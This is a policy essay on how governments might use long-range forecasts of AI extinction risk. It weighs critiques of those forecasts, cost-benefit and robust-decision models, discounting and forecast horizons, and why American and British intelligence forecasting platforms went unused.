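Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI extinction forecasts are too high. One reason they give is that the logarithmic rule penalizes underestimates so heavily that an unsure forecaster should report the top of their range. The best report is actually the mean. A forecaster who thinks 0.1 percent and 10 percent are equally likely to be right should say 5.05 percent, and if those beliefs are sound, such events will happen 5.05 percent of the time. Psychological studies support their suspicion better. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several in which people overestimated rare events, and others in which people avoided answers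 near 0 or 100 percent and averaging many answers did not correct this. These studies do not show how large the error would be for AI.

### The duty to explain, and what the critics would do instead

The argument so far shows only that the forecasts are weak, and governments often act on weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore add the principle from political philosophy that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies harmed by the ban could fairly ask why they should bear that loss for a speculative risk.

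The principle applies mainly to restrictions. It is a weaker objection to funding safety research, which costs taxpayers money but restricts no one. It also protects people burdened by a restriction more clearly than people endangered by a technology, who could reasonably object that they didn't consent to the risk either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because advocates use high extinction estimates to justify them. People who think imposing a risk of death needs at least as much justification as a ban will not accept that burden of proof.

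Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to set aside extinction probabilities and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. They still see a use for forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a relevant record on them, but the milestones have to be meaningful. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it was of very little use to policymakers.

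### Three replies

**Not knowing the risk also means not knowing that it is small.** Narayanan and Kapoor end by saying that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), and they promise to argue for this in a later essay. But this is also a claim about the probability of extinction, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject. If uncertainty rules out confident claims that AI is dangerous, it should rule out this one too.

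In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* about a rapid leap to superintelligence, accuses the critics of assuming that if you are uncertain enough, you should "act as if you're certain that it's safe". It gives the example of early March 2020, when some people saw COVID-19 cases growing and expected a pandemic. Others thought too many steps remained unproven, but waiting for proof would have meant acting too late.

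The COVID example supports acting on incomplete evidence, but governments in March 2020 had rising case counts and a history of pandemics to go on, and neither exists for AI extinction. Ignorance about a risk also does not imply that the risk is large. titotal imagines someone who knows little about volcanoes and, out of modesty, gives a 5 percent chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The critics have never said that governments should do nothing. The reply rebuts their claim that restrictions would raise the risk, but it does not make a figure such as 3 percent any more reliable.

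**Setting priorities implies probabilities anyway.** A government that refuses to spend $1 billion to eliminate the risk of a $1 trillion loss is acting as if that risk were below 0.1 percent. Leaving the number unstated makes it harder to challenge. Alexander adds that words are a poor substitute, since "unlikely" could mean 5 percent or 25 percent, and some decisions depend on which. The critics also use numbers this way. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a 15 percent estimate of doom techno-optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that it was about a thousand times too high for that label, which implies that a techno-optimist's estimate would be around 0.015 percent.

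But a probability can rarely be inferred so neatly from a decision, because a government might refuse to pay for a measure that it doubts would work or that would violate someone's rights. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* describes a way to choose without probabilities: propose options, criticise them, and repeat until only one survives. However, critics of an expensive measure will soon ask how likely the danger is. A commenter on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* observes that a measure that halves a risk does so whatever the starting figure. That helps an official compare two ways of reducing the same risk, but not choose between halving the risk from AI and halving the risk from pandemics.

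Molly Hickman, then a product manager at Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that stating probabilities helps people compare views and see who is repeatedly wrong. In one of her examples, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's overall estimate. Hickman seems not to have noticed, but the error supports her argument, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had just called the risk "negligible".

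Hickman also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent by 11 February, while some news outlets were still publishing articles that said it would not happen. Readers could see the forecast change and then check it against events. Nobody will be able to check an extinction forecast this way, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relationship to views about 2100. Some accountability is possible without numbers. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* scored verbal forecasts in fourteen documents on politics by inferring the probabilities behind the words. But stated numbers avoid this guesswork and make it much easier to hold people to the testable steps in their reasoning.

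### Choosing policies that work across many probabilities

A third position is that the disagreement will last, so governments should look for policies that don't depend on settling it. Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when the people involved can't agree on the probabilities, or on how actions lead to outcomes. In one approach, robust decision-making, the analyst works out how each available policy would perform under many different assumptions, looks for the conditions in which it fails badly, and favours a policy that does tolerably well under nearly all the assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor adopt a similar test in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), preferring policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their own main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

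In an example with invented figures, a government compares two policies for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. A law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents would cost $1 billion, save $2 billion by exposing ordinary security failures, and cut the risk by one hundredth. A ban on open models would cost $500 billion and cut the risk by a fifth.

| Chance of catastrophe | Net benefit of reporting law | Net benefit of ban |
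|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1.1 billion | −$498 billion |
| 0.38% | $4.8 billion | −$424 billion |
| 3% | $31 billion | $100 billion |
| 10% | $101 billion | $1,500 billion |

The reporting law is better than doing nothing whatever the probability of extinction, even zero, so a government can pass it without deciding whose estimate is right. The ban is worthwhile only if the probability is above 2.5 percent, and the government is no closer to knowing whether it is.

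A common robust method for such cases is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Suppose the government has the political support to pass either the reporting law or the ban, but not both. If it considers probabilities up to 3 percent, the maximum regret is $69 billion for the reporting law and $499 billion for the ban, so it should choose the reporting law. If it considers probabilities up to 10 percent, the reporting law's maximum regret rises to about $1.4 trillion, so it should choose the ban. The government can use this rule without settling on a single probability, but its choice still depends on the range it considers. Hickman raises a similar objection when she asks the critics what range of estimates they want policies to suit.

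Legislators writing a reporting law must still decide which incidents count and how quickly companies must report them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) warns that the European reporting duty has important limits, and that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law according to its purpose. A reporting law also does not specify what a government should do when a report is alarming.

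*AI as Normal Technology* has the same limit. It lists several kinds of policy that should help whatever happens, including whistleblower protection, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. It also cautiously recommends promoting open models, while conceding that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to be ready to change course. But promoting open models is not robust by their own test, and their support for it depends on their view that uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely.

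### What each side has added since 2024

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor tried to explain how AI extinction differs from other uncertain dangers. They call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could show this. An asteroid with a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth is a speculative risk, because better measurements will show whether it is on course to hit. Nuclear war is not, because its probability mostly depends on events that haven't happened yet. Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals as speculative.

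The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction. It points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. A quarter of those on Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and a quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Unknown facts, such as a leader's intentions, could settle that question as well. The project acknowledges that AI is the harder case but considers this a difference of degree. This seems right, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 statement that the lack of a reference class was a matter of degree. It does not refute their main argument, however, because a large enough difference in degree can make a forecast useless.

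Later that year, Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on observing the present. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warns against "the false comfort of prediction" and describes plans for a system to detect when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. In November they and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Both sides support independent audits, whistleblower protection and more government expertise, and oppose giving current AI control of critical systems. They agreed on this without settling how likely extinction is. They also agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. AI's new results in research mathematics already make that forecast look too cautious, so agreement between opponents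 doesn't guarantee that a forecast is accurate.

The camps still disagree widely about stronger measures. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that six authors, two of whom had worked on *AI 2027*, wanted to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. Under their proposal, Plan A, the United States and China would make an agreement that each could verify. The reasons given in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) are the speed of change, disruption to society and the fact that nobody can rule out existential risk. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware for verification would cost less than $10 billion, perhaps adding 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Those figures exclude the much larger loss from delaying AI's benefits, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how large the risk is.

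*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, proposes a test for strong measures. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. They write mainly about misuse, such as cyberattacks, and argue that restricting access to advanced AI would gain a few months at most, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. The test is more useful than a general ban on unreliable probabilities, since it lets modest measures go ahead on modest evidence. But it doesn't specify how much evidence a drastic measure would need, which must depend partly on how bad the harm could be.

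*Radical Optionality* (2026) starts from deep uncertainty, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but argues that governments must start building institutions to oversee transformative AI before they know what the risks are, because the work will take years. The proposal assumes "a real possibility" that such AI will arrive within ten years. It does not need a precise probability, but a government would still have to judge whether this is likely enough to justify the expense.

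## Models of what a long-range forecast is worth to a decision-maker

The probability at which a government should act on a danger depends on how much acting would cost and how much it would achieve. A forecast can affect that decision only if at least one answer the forecasters might give would change what the government does.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A policy costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk. Without the policy, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. The difference, *p* × *r* × *L*, is the policy's expected benefit, so a government that cares about expected losses should act if

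*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

The right-hand side of the second version is the break-even probability. In the earlier example of a ban on open AI models, it was $500 billion divided by a fifth of $100 trillion, or 2.5 percent. A forecast is useful for this decision if it could move an official's estimate from one side of 2.5 percent to the other.

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the AI experts put it at 3 percent. If a policy cut that risk by a tenth, it would save, in expectation, about 3 million of the eight billion people alive on the lower forecast and 24 million on the higher one. Comparing this benefit with the policy's cost in dollars requires a value for each life. At $1 million per life, a tenth of what American agencies typically use, the loss from extinction would be $8,000 trillion.

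| Cost of the policy | Break-even probability | Decision at 0.38% | Decision at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.00125% | Act | Act |
| $1 trillion | 0.125% | Act | Act |
| $10 trillion | 1.25% | Do not act | Act |
| $30 trillion | 3.75% | Do not act | Do not act |

The two figures lead to different decisions only if the policy costs between about $3 trillion and $24 trillion. Suppose a government thinks the two figures equally likely and is considering the $10 trillion policy. Its average estimate is 1.69 percent, so it should act, with an expected net gain of about $3.5 trillion. If it could first find out which figure was correct, it would act only if it was 3 percent, and its expected net gain would rise to $7 trillion. A perfect forecast would therefore be worth about $3.5 trillion to this government, but it would be worth nothing for the $10 billion policy, which the government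 should adopt under either figure.

The range of policy costs over which the forecasters' disagreement affects the decision depends on *r*. Nobody has shown that any $10 billion programme would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. A programme that cut it by one part in ten thousand would be worth $24 billion if the risk is 3 percent and $3 billion if it is 0.38 percent, so a policy with that effect and a cost between those amounts would be worth funding only under the higher forecast.

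### Uncertainty about what a policy would achieve

Because the formula multiplies *p* by *r*, an eightfold error in either has the same effect on the result. Forecasters have spent far more effort on *p*. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did consider what would happen if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. They expected the average severity of each risk to fall by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, but still gave all 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This suggests they expected only modest gains. These estimates don't include a value of *r* for any particular policy, and a change on a severity scale can't be converted into one.

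In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculated the share of GDP that the United States should spend each year to reduce this risk, counting only people alive today and valuing each life at $10 million. The baseline case assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction, arriving once, after ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent and rises to 23.2 percent if the risk is 2 percent. If the risk stays at 1 percent but spending can remove at most a fifth of it, optimal spending is 5.9 percent of GDP, compared with 20.8 percent if spending can remove up to four-fifths.

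Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent and the share of it that could be removed from between 0 and 100 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school reports Jones's conclusion that the country should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

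However, the baseline case fails the break-even test. In the model, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, removes a quarter of a 1 percent risk, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million a life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth $33,000. The model appears to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year in the cost. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, would return about 41 cents each, so the optimal spending on these assumptions is zero.

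Jones is still right that a government should pay a great deal for measures that work, because if a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. But whether it should spend 8 percent of GDP or nothing depends on how well the measures work, and the model includes no data on that.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the American government should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Their argument uses only the methods the government already applies to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

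"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk over the next hundred years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 percent. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85 percent a decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 percent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

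Shulman and Thornley then list measures such as prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over a decade and the reduction in risk at 0.1 percentage points or more. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, these are worth $1.27 trillion.
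3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7 percent a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The pair consider these assumptions conservative. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

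The 0.1-point reduction is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of possible worlds that match current evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and say they lack the space for a full defence. The reduction would remove about 5 percent of their estimated risk, but in Jones's baseline case $400 billion would remove less than half of 1 percent. At that rate the programme's benefits would fall to about $53 billion and it would fail the test, though neither value of *r* comes from a measurement.

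Their argument also depends on *p* more than it seems to, because a programme can't remove more risk than there is. On their cautious assumptions, the programme has to cut the risk by about 0.062 percentage points to pay for itself. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 and a 9 percent chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity. The chance of 5 billion deaths should lie between these, or between about 0.13 and 1.2 percent a decade if the risk is steady. The programme would need to remove a twentieth of the risk at the top of that range but almost half at the bottom, which is much harder to believe.

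Officials can justify spending on pandemic prevention without taking a view on whether engineered pathogens could kill everyone. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century, so the risk is roughly 1 percent a year, and cutting it by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that. An official who accepts this calculation can fund the measures on that basis, but no comparable calculation is available for AI.

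### Discounting, tiny probabilities and side effects

Governments discount future benefits because money spent now could earn a return elsewhere and because people prefer benefits sooner. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies use annual rates between 2 and 7 percent. The choice of rate matters moderately over ten years, but over the period to 2100 it can matter more than the forecast. The table shows the present value of cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth, again valuing each life at $1 million, if all the benefit comes in 2100, 74 years from now.

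| Annual discount rate | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 trillion | $24 trillion |
| 2% | $700 billion | $5.5 trillion |
| 3% | $340 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| 7% | $20 billion | $160 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 percent divides the value by about 35, while switching from the experts' forecast to the superforecasters' divides it by eight. A $100 billion policy passes on both forecasts at 3 percent, but only on the experts' forecast at 7 percent. These figures assume the least favourable timing. If the danger peaks in the 2030s, the value is much less sensitive to the rate, so officials who discount need to know when the risk occurs as well as how large it is by 2100.

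*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) adds that the risk of extinction is itself a reason to discount, because people value a benefit less if they may not live to enjoy it. In its model, a greater threat therefore makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in avoiding it. This may help explain why governments spend so little on these risks, but it does not justify the low spending. The effect is small when the annual risk is low. A 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.04 percent a year, which would raise a 3 percent discount rate to only 3.04 percent.

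Some philosophers would count future generations in *L* and barely discount them, which makes the break-even probability extremely small. If *L* includes 100 trillion future people at $1 million each, a policy that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth $100 billion. No forecasting method could show whether a policy had achieved this, and almost any expensive proposal would pass if its supporters could describe some way it might help. Shulman and Thornley agree that this argument "overshoots", because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and they say no democratic government could keep such a policy. They would instead count citizens' own concern for the future. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges where survivors could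 rebuild.

Leaving out future generations only partly answers the objection to tiny probabilities. A 1 percent chance of dying within a decade is not tiny, but any single measure may reduce it by only a tiny amount. The size of the reduction also depends on what else the government has done. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, safer research and better pathogen monitoring would each cut a 1 percent risk by half a percentage point if adopted alone. Once one is in place, adding the other cuts the risk by only a quarter of a point.

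Side effects can make the two forecasts lead to different decisions even when a policy costs almost nothing. A hypothetical programme that collects dangerous viruses to design vaccines cuts the risk of extinction from pandemics by a tenth, but adds 0.1 percentage points of risk because a virus could leak from one of its laboratories. If the original risk is 3 percent, the programme removes 0.3 points and adds 0.1, so it makes people safer. If the original risk is 0.38 percent, it removes only 0.038 points and still adds 0.1, so it makes people less safe, which is a reason to refuse it even if it is free. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of their measures on nuclear risk.

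### Rigor, relevance and the best distance to forecast

The questions that matter most to these calculations are the hardest to check. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger and colleagues, describes this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A question about next year's AI test scores is rigorous because everyone will soon know the answer, but that answer may be of little help in estimating the risk of extinction. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to learn from it, though the question is plainly relevant.

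One proposal is to ask forecasters both short-run and long-run questions. The short-run questions would cover early signs of danger, and organisers would choose them partly by how much each answer should change people's long-run estimates. For the long-run questions, organisers would add reciprocal scoring to give forecasters quick feedback. Economists similarly estimate how a childhood programme will affect participants as adults by combining several early outcomes that tend to go with the adult outcome.

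Karger and colleagues also tried to work out how far ahead forecasts are most useful. They used their formula of accuracy multiplied by rapidity of delivery, which here means how much time a forecast leaves to act. For a question that resolves in *t* years, the two parts are:

Accuracy = short-term accuracy × *d*^√*t*

Time to act = log(√(1 + *t*)) + 0.1

The number *d* is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means accuracy fades faster. Because of the square root, accuracy falls quickly in the first few years and more slowly later. The score for time to act also rises fastest at first, since five years' warning is much better than one, but 55 is hardly better than 50. The authors do not state the base of the logarithm, but base 10 reproduces their results and keeps the score between 0 and 1, as they intend, for the 50 years they consider. The table sets short-term accuracy at 1.

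| Years ahead | Time to act | Accuracy, *d* = 0.75 | Usefulness, *d* = 0.75 | Accuracy, *d* = 0.9 | Usefulness, *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

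If accuracy fades quickly, forecasts are most useful about six years ahead, within the authors' range of 5 to 10. If it fades slowly, they are most useful about 24 years ahead, within the authors' range of 20 to 40, but a forecast for any date between 10 and 50 years away is at least 93 percent as useful as the best one.

The parameters are guesses, and Karger and colleagues call the curves hypothetical. They chose 0.9 on the assumption that reciprocal scoring would slow the loss of accuracy, an assumption nobody has tested over decades. The value of *d* also probably varies by topic. In the 25-year study of world politics, accuracy faded much faster for forecasts about borders than for those about nuclear proliferation.

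The model also leaves out relevance, as its authors acknowledge. Even an accurate six-year forecast of extinction would be of little use, because almost everyone agrees that the chance is close to zero. A useful six-year forecast has to be about something else that bears on extinction. Suppose such a forecast captures only half of what an official needs to know. With *d* at 0.75, its usefulness drops from 0.26 to 0.13, and a 24-year forecast of the danger itself, at 0.20, becomes the better choice. The authors suspect that relevance may instead decline as the horizon lengthens, since good questions about the far future are harder to write. An official therefore can't use the model to choose a horizon, but it shows that the choice depends on how fast accuracy fades and how good the short-run indicators are.

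### When short-run forecasts can replace long-run ones

The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen give a reason to prefer short-run forecasts that doesn't depend on long-run forecasts being inaccurate. A government that can keep adjusting a policy doesn't need to know today what conditions will be in 30 years, because it will get better forecasts as the date approaches. Their paper *Prediction* (2018, published in a journal in 2021) models how far this holds when adjustment is expensive.

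In each period, a decision-maker chooses the level of some policy, such as a tax or the height of a flood wall. The best level changes over time. The decision-maker loses half the square of the gap between the chosen level and the best one. Changing the level also costs α/2 times the square of the change, for some number α, which makes sudden changes expensive. Raising a wall by ten units at once costs 50α, but raising it by one unit in each of ten periods costs only 5α. Early warning should therefore be valuable, and more valuable when α is larger.

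In Millner and Heyen's model, new forecasts arrive every period for every future date. They show that the best choice is a weighted average of the current level and the levels the decision-maker expects to need in each later period, with less weight on more distant periods. An α of 3 is high enough that the decision-maker responds to less than a tenth of the variation in conditions. With that α, and with each period counting for 5 percent less than the one before, the weight falls by about 45 percent with each further period, so conditions ten periods away get about 0.2 percent of the weight of current conditions.

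In one model, the decision-maker has a limited amount of accuracy to divide among forecasts at different distances. When forecasts are updated regularly, the decision-maker puts most of it into those one to four periods ahead. Very little goes to forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when adjustment is very costly and the distant future is very uncertain. If forecasts never improved as a date came closer, long-run accuracy would often be the better choice, because the distant future is more uncertain and early warning helps with many decisions.

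A period in this model is the time between forecast updates, which could be a day or a decade. If forecasters update every year and the government responds, one to four periods is one to four years. The American law on catastrophic risk requires a new assessment only once every ten years, so an official who relied on those reports alone would need forecasts reaching decades ahead. More frequent reports could therefore be worth more than longer-range ones.

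Millner and Heyen state two limits of their model that matter for existential risk. The model's decision-maker loses as much from doing too much as from doing too little, whereas preparing too little for extinction is far worse than preparing too much. The decision-maker also can't influence the conditions being forecast. They think the model suits a town adapting to climate change but not the world's efforts to limit it, and preventing a catastrophe is more like limiting climate change. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the contrasting case of a farmer who has to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it when the weather turns out badly.

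Slow preparation puts a government in the farmer's position. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2 percent chance of a pandemic in ten years' time that would cost $10 trillion. Factories for vaccines and protective equipment would cost $200 billion and halve the damage, but would take eight years to build. The break-even probability is 4 percent, so without more information the government should not build them. It could buy one of two forecasts:

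- A perfect forecast that arrives two years before the pandemic would be worth nothing, because the factories couldn't be ready in time.
- A rough forecast available now would put the chance at either 10 percent or 1 percent, with a one in nine chance of the higher answer. The government would build only after the higher answer, for an expected net gain of $300 billion. Since that answer comes up one time in nine, the forecast is worth about $33 billion.

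If the factories took one year to build, the two-year forecast would be worth much more. The government would build only if the pandemic was certain to come, and the forecast would be worth 2 percent of $4.8 trillion, or $96 billion.

Irreversible harm has the same effect. Once someone publishes a method for making a virus more contagious, or releases a dangerous AI model for anyone to download, a government can't take it back, and after extinction no one could adjust policy at all. Short-run forecasts can still help, but only if they leave enough time to prevent the harm.

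A government can sometimes make short-run forecasts more useful by preparing part of its response in advance. In the pandemic example, suppose that spending $10 billion now to design the factories, secure the sites and pass the necessary laws would cut the building time from eight years to one. If the government could rely on getting two years' warning, this spending would be worthwhile, because it would raise the value of the forecast from zero to $96 billion.

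## Interviews and testimony: why officials leave forecasts unused

American and British intelligence agencies have both run platforms that gave officials thousands of forecasts about world events, and both platforms have closed. Interviews with officials, and testimony from people who tried to sell or promote forecasting inside government, explain much of what went wrong. Because these forecasts were about the near future, only some of the lessons apply to forecasts about 2100.

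### Two platforms and how they ended

In 2010, the office of the US Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence services, began running the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. People in a prediction market trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 for a North Korean nuclear test sells for 60 cents, the traders collectively think the chance of a test is about 60 percent. This market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it.

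Analysts rarely passed these forecasts on to policymakers. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) investigated why in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. One of their interviewees estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports, or one report for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. The market also had no agency to run it permanently. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who work across the agencies, agreed to run it and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods, not to operate a finished system, and funding ran out in 2020.

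From 2010 to 2015 IARPA also paid for a contest between research teams, in which participants stated probabilities directly instead of trading. The Good Judgment Project, which trained its forecasters, put them in teams and gave more weight to the best forecasters' predictions, won the contest. Its forecasts were more accurate than the market's. The agencies circulated its training material, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include such forecasts in a finished report.

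Perhaps analysts ignored the market because it was no better than their own work. Samotin and colleagues find the neglect puzzling, partly because a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner had found the market more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. Five analysts unconnected with the reports stated their own forecasts, then inferred the probabilities that the reports implied. Mandel (2019) disputed the result in a commentary, *Too soon to tell*. Under this method, a report could score poorly because it was wrong or because a reader misjudged what its author meant. If the market had no advantage, analysts had more reason to ignore it, but they could still have used it as a second opinion, since combining forecasts usually improves accuracy.

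The British platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to answer questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date. In about a year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and elsewhere made more than 10,000 forecasts. By February 2023 the platform had about 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme that had agreed to ask its own participants the same questions about science and technology. At least part of the government still wanted such a service in August 2024, when the Cabinet Office (2024) published a notice seeking a supplier of crowd-forecasting software.

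The best public evidence that Cosmic Bazaar has closed is the journalist Sasha Ingber's 2026 interview with Adam Siegel, in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies, militaries*. Siegel co-founded Cultivate Labs, which wrote software for both the American and the British platforms. Ingber reports, without giving a date or reason, that Cosmic Bazaar ended, but that its forecasting work may resume through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank.

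In June 2022, a report by Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, included a chapter headed "Cosmic Bazaar: a model for success?" One reason for optimism was that Cosmic Bazaar, unlike the American market, had a natural owner in the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who ran it and whose office leads the methods of British intelligence analysis. The American market's history suggests that a platform will not last without an owner. Cosmic Bazaar closed anyway, which suggests that having an owner is not enough, although a budget cut or a change of supplier could also explain the closure.

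### What 25 American officials blamed

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals for half an hour each between June 2021 and May 2022. They had worked in government for a median of 12 years, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to National Security Advisor, and all knew about the forecasting projects. The researchers had drawn up five possible explanations for why officials neglected the forecasts, based on earlier research on technology, risk communication and bureaucracy. The table shows how many interviewees gave an answer fitting each one.

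| Explanation | Interviewees | Share | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using forecasts, and no office has the job of promoting them |
| Lack of interest | 14 | 56% | Decision-makers don't see how to act on a numerical probability |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 12 | 48% | Analysts and readers don't know the platforms' track record |
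| Difficulty of use | 2 | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
| Opacity | 2 | 8% | People distrust methods they don't know |

These shares are easy to misread because they come mainly from answers to a question about the best way to get new forecasting programmes "past the R&D stage" and make them permanent. People asked this will naturally talk about budgets, sponsors and legal mandates. If the researchers had asked about the last time someone read a forecast and ignored it, they might have heard more about the forecast itself.

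The coding was also generous, because the researchers say an answer counted towards an explanation if any one of them saw a connection, though they also report debating disagreements until all three agreed. The average interview counted towards 1.8 explanations. So 60 percent means that 15 people said something related to bureaucratic politics, not that they considered it the main obstacle. The gap between the top three explanations and the bottom two is far too large to be chance, but the first and third are only three people apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

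The researchers found most of the interviewees through forecasting projects or their own academic work, and some interviewees suggested colleagues. These people probably liked forecasting more than most officials do. They also had to know of the platforms to take part, so ignorance of the platforms' accuracy is probably more common across government than the 48 percent found among interviewees.

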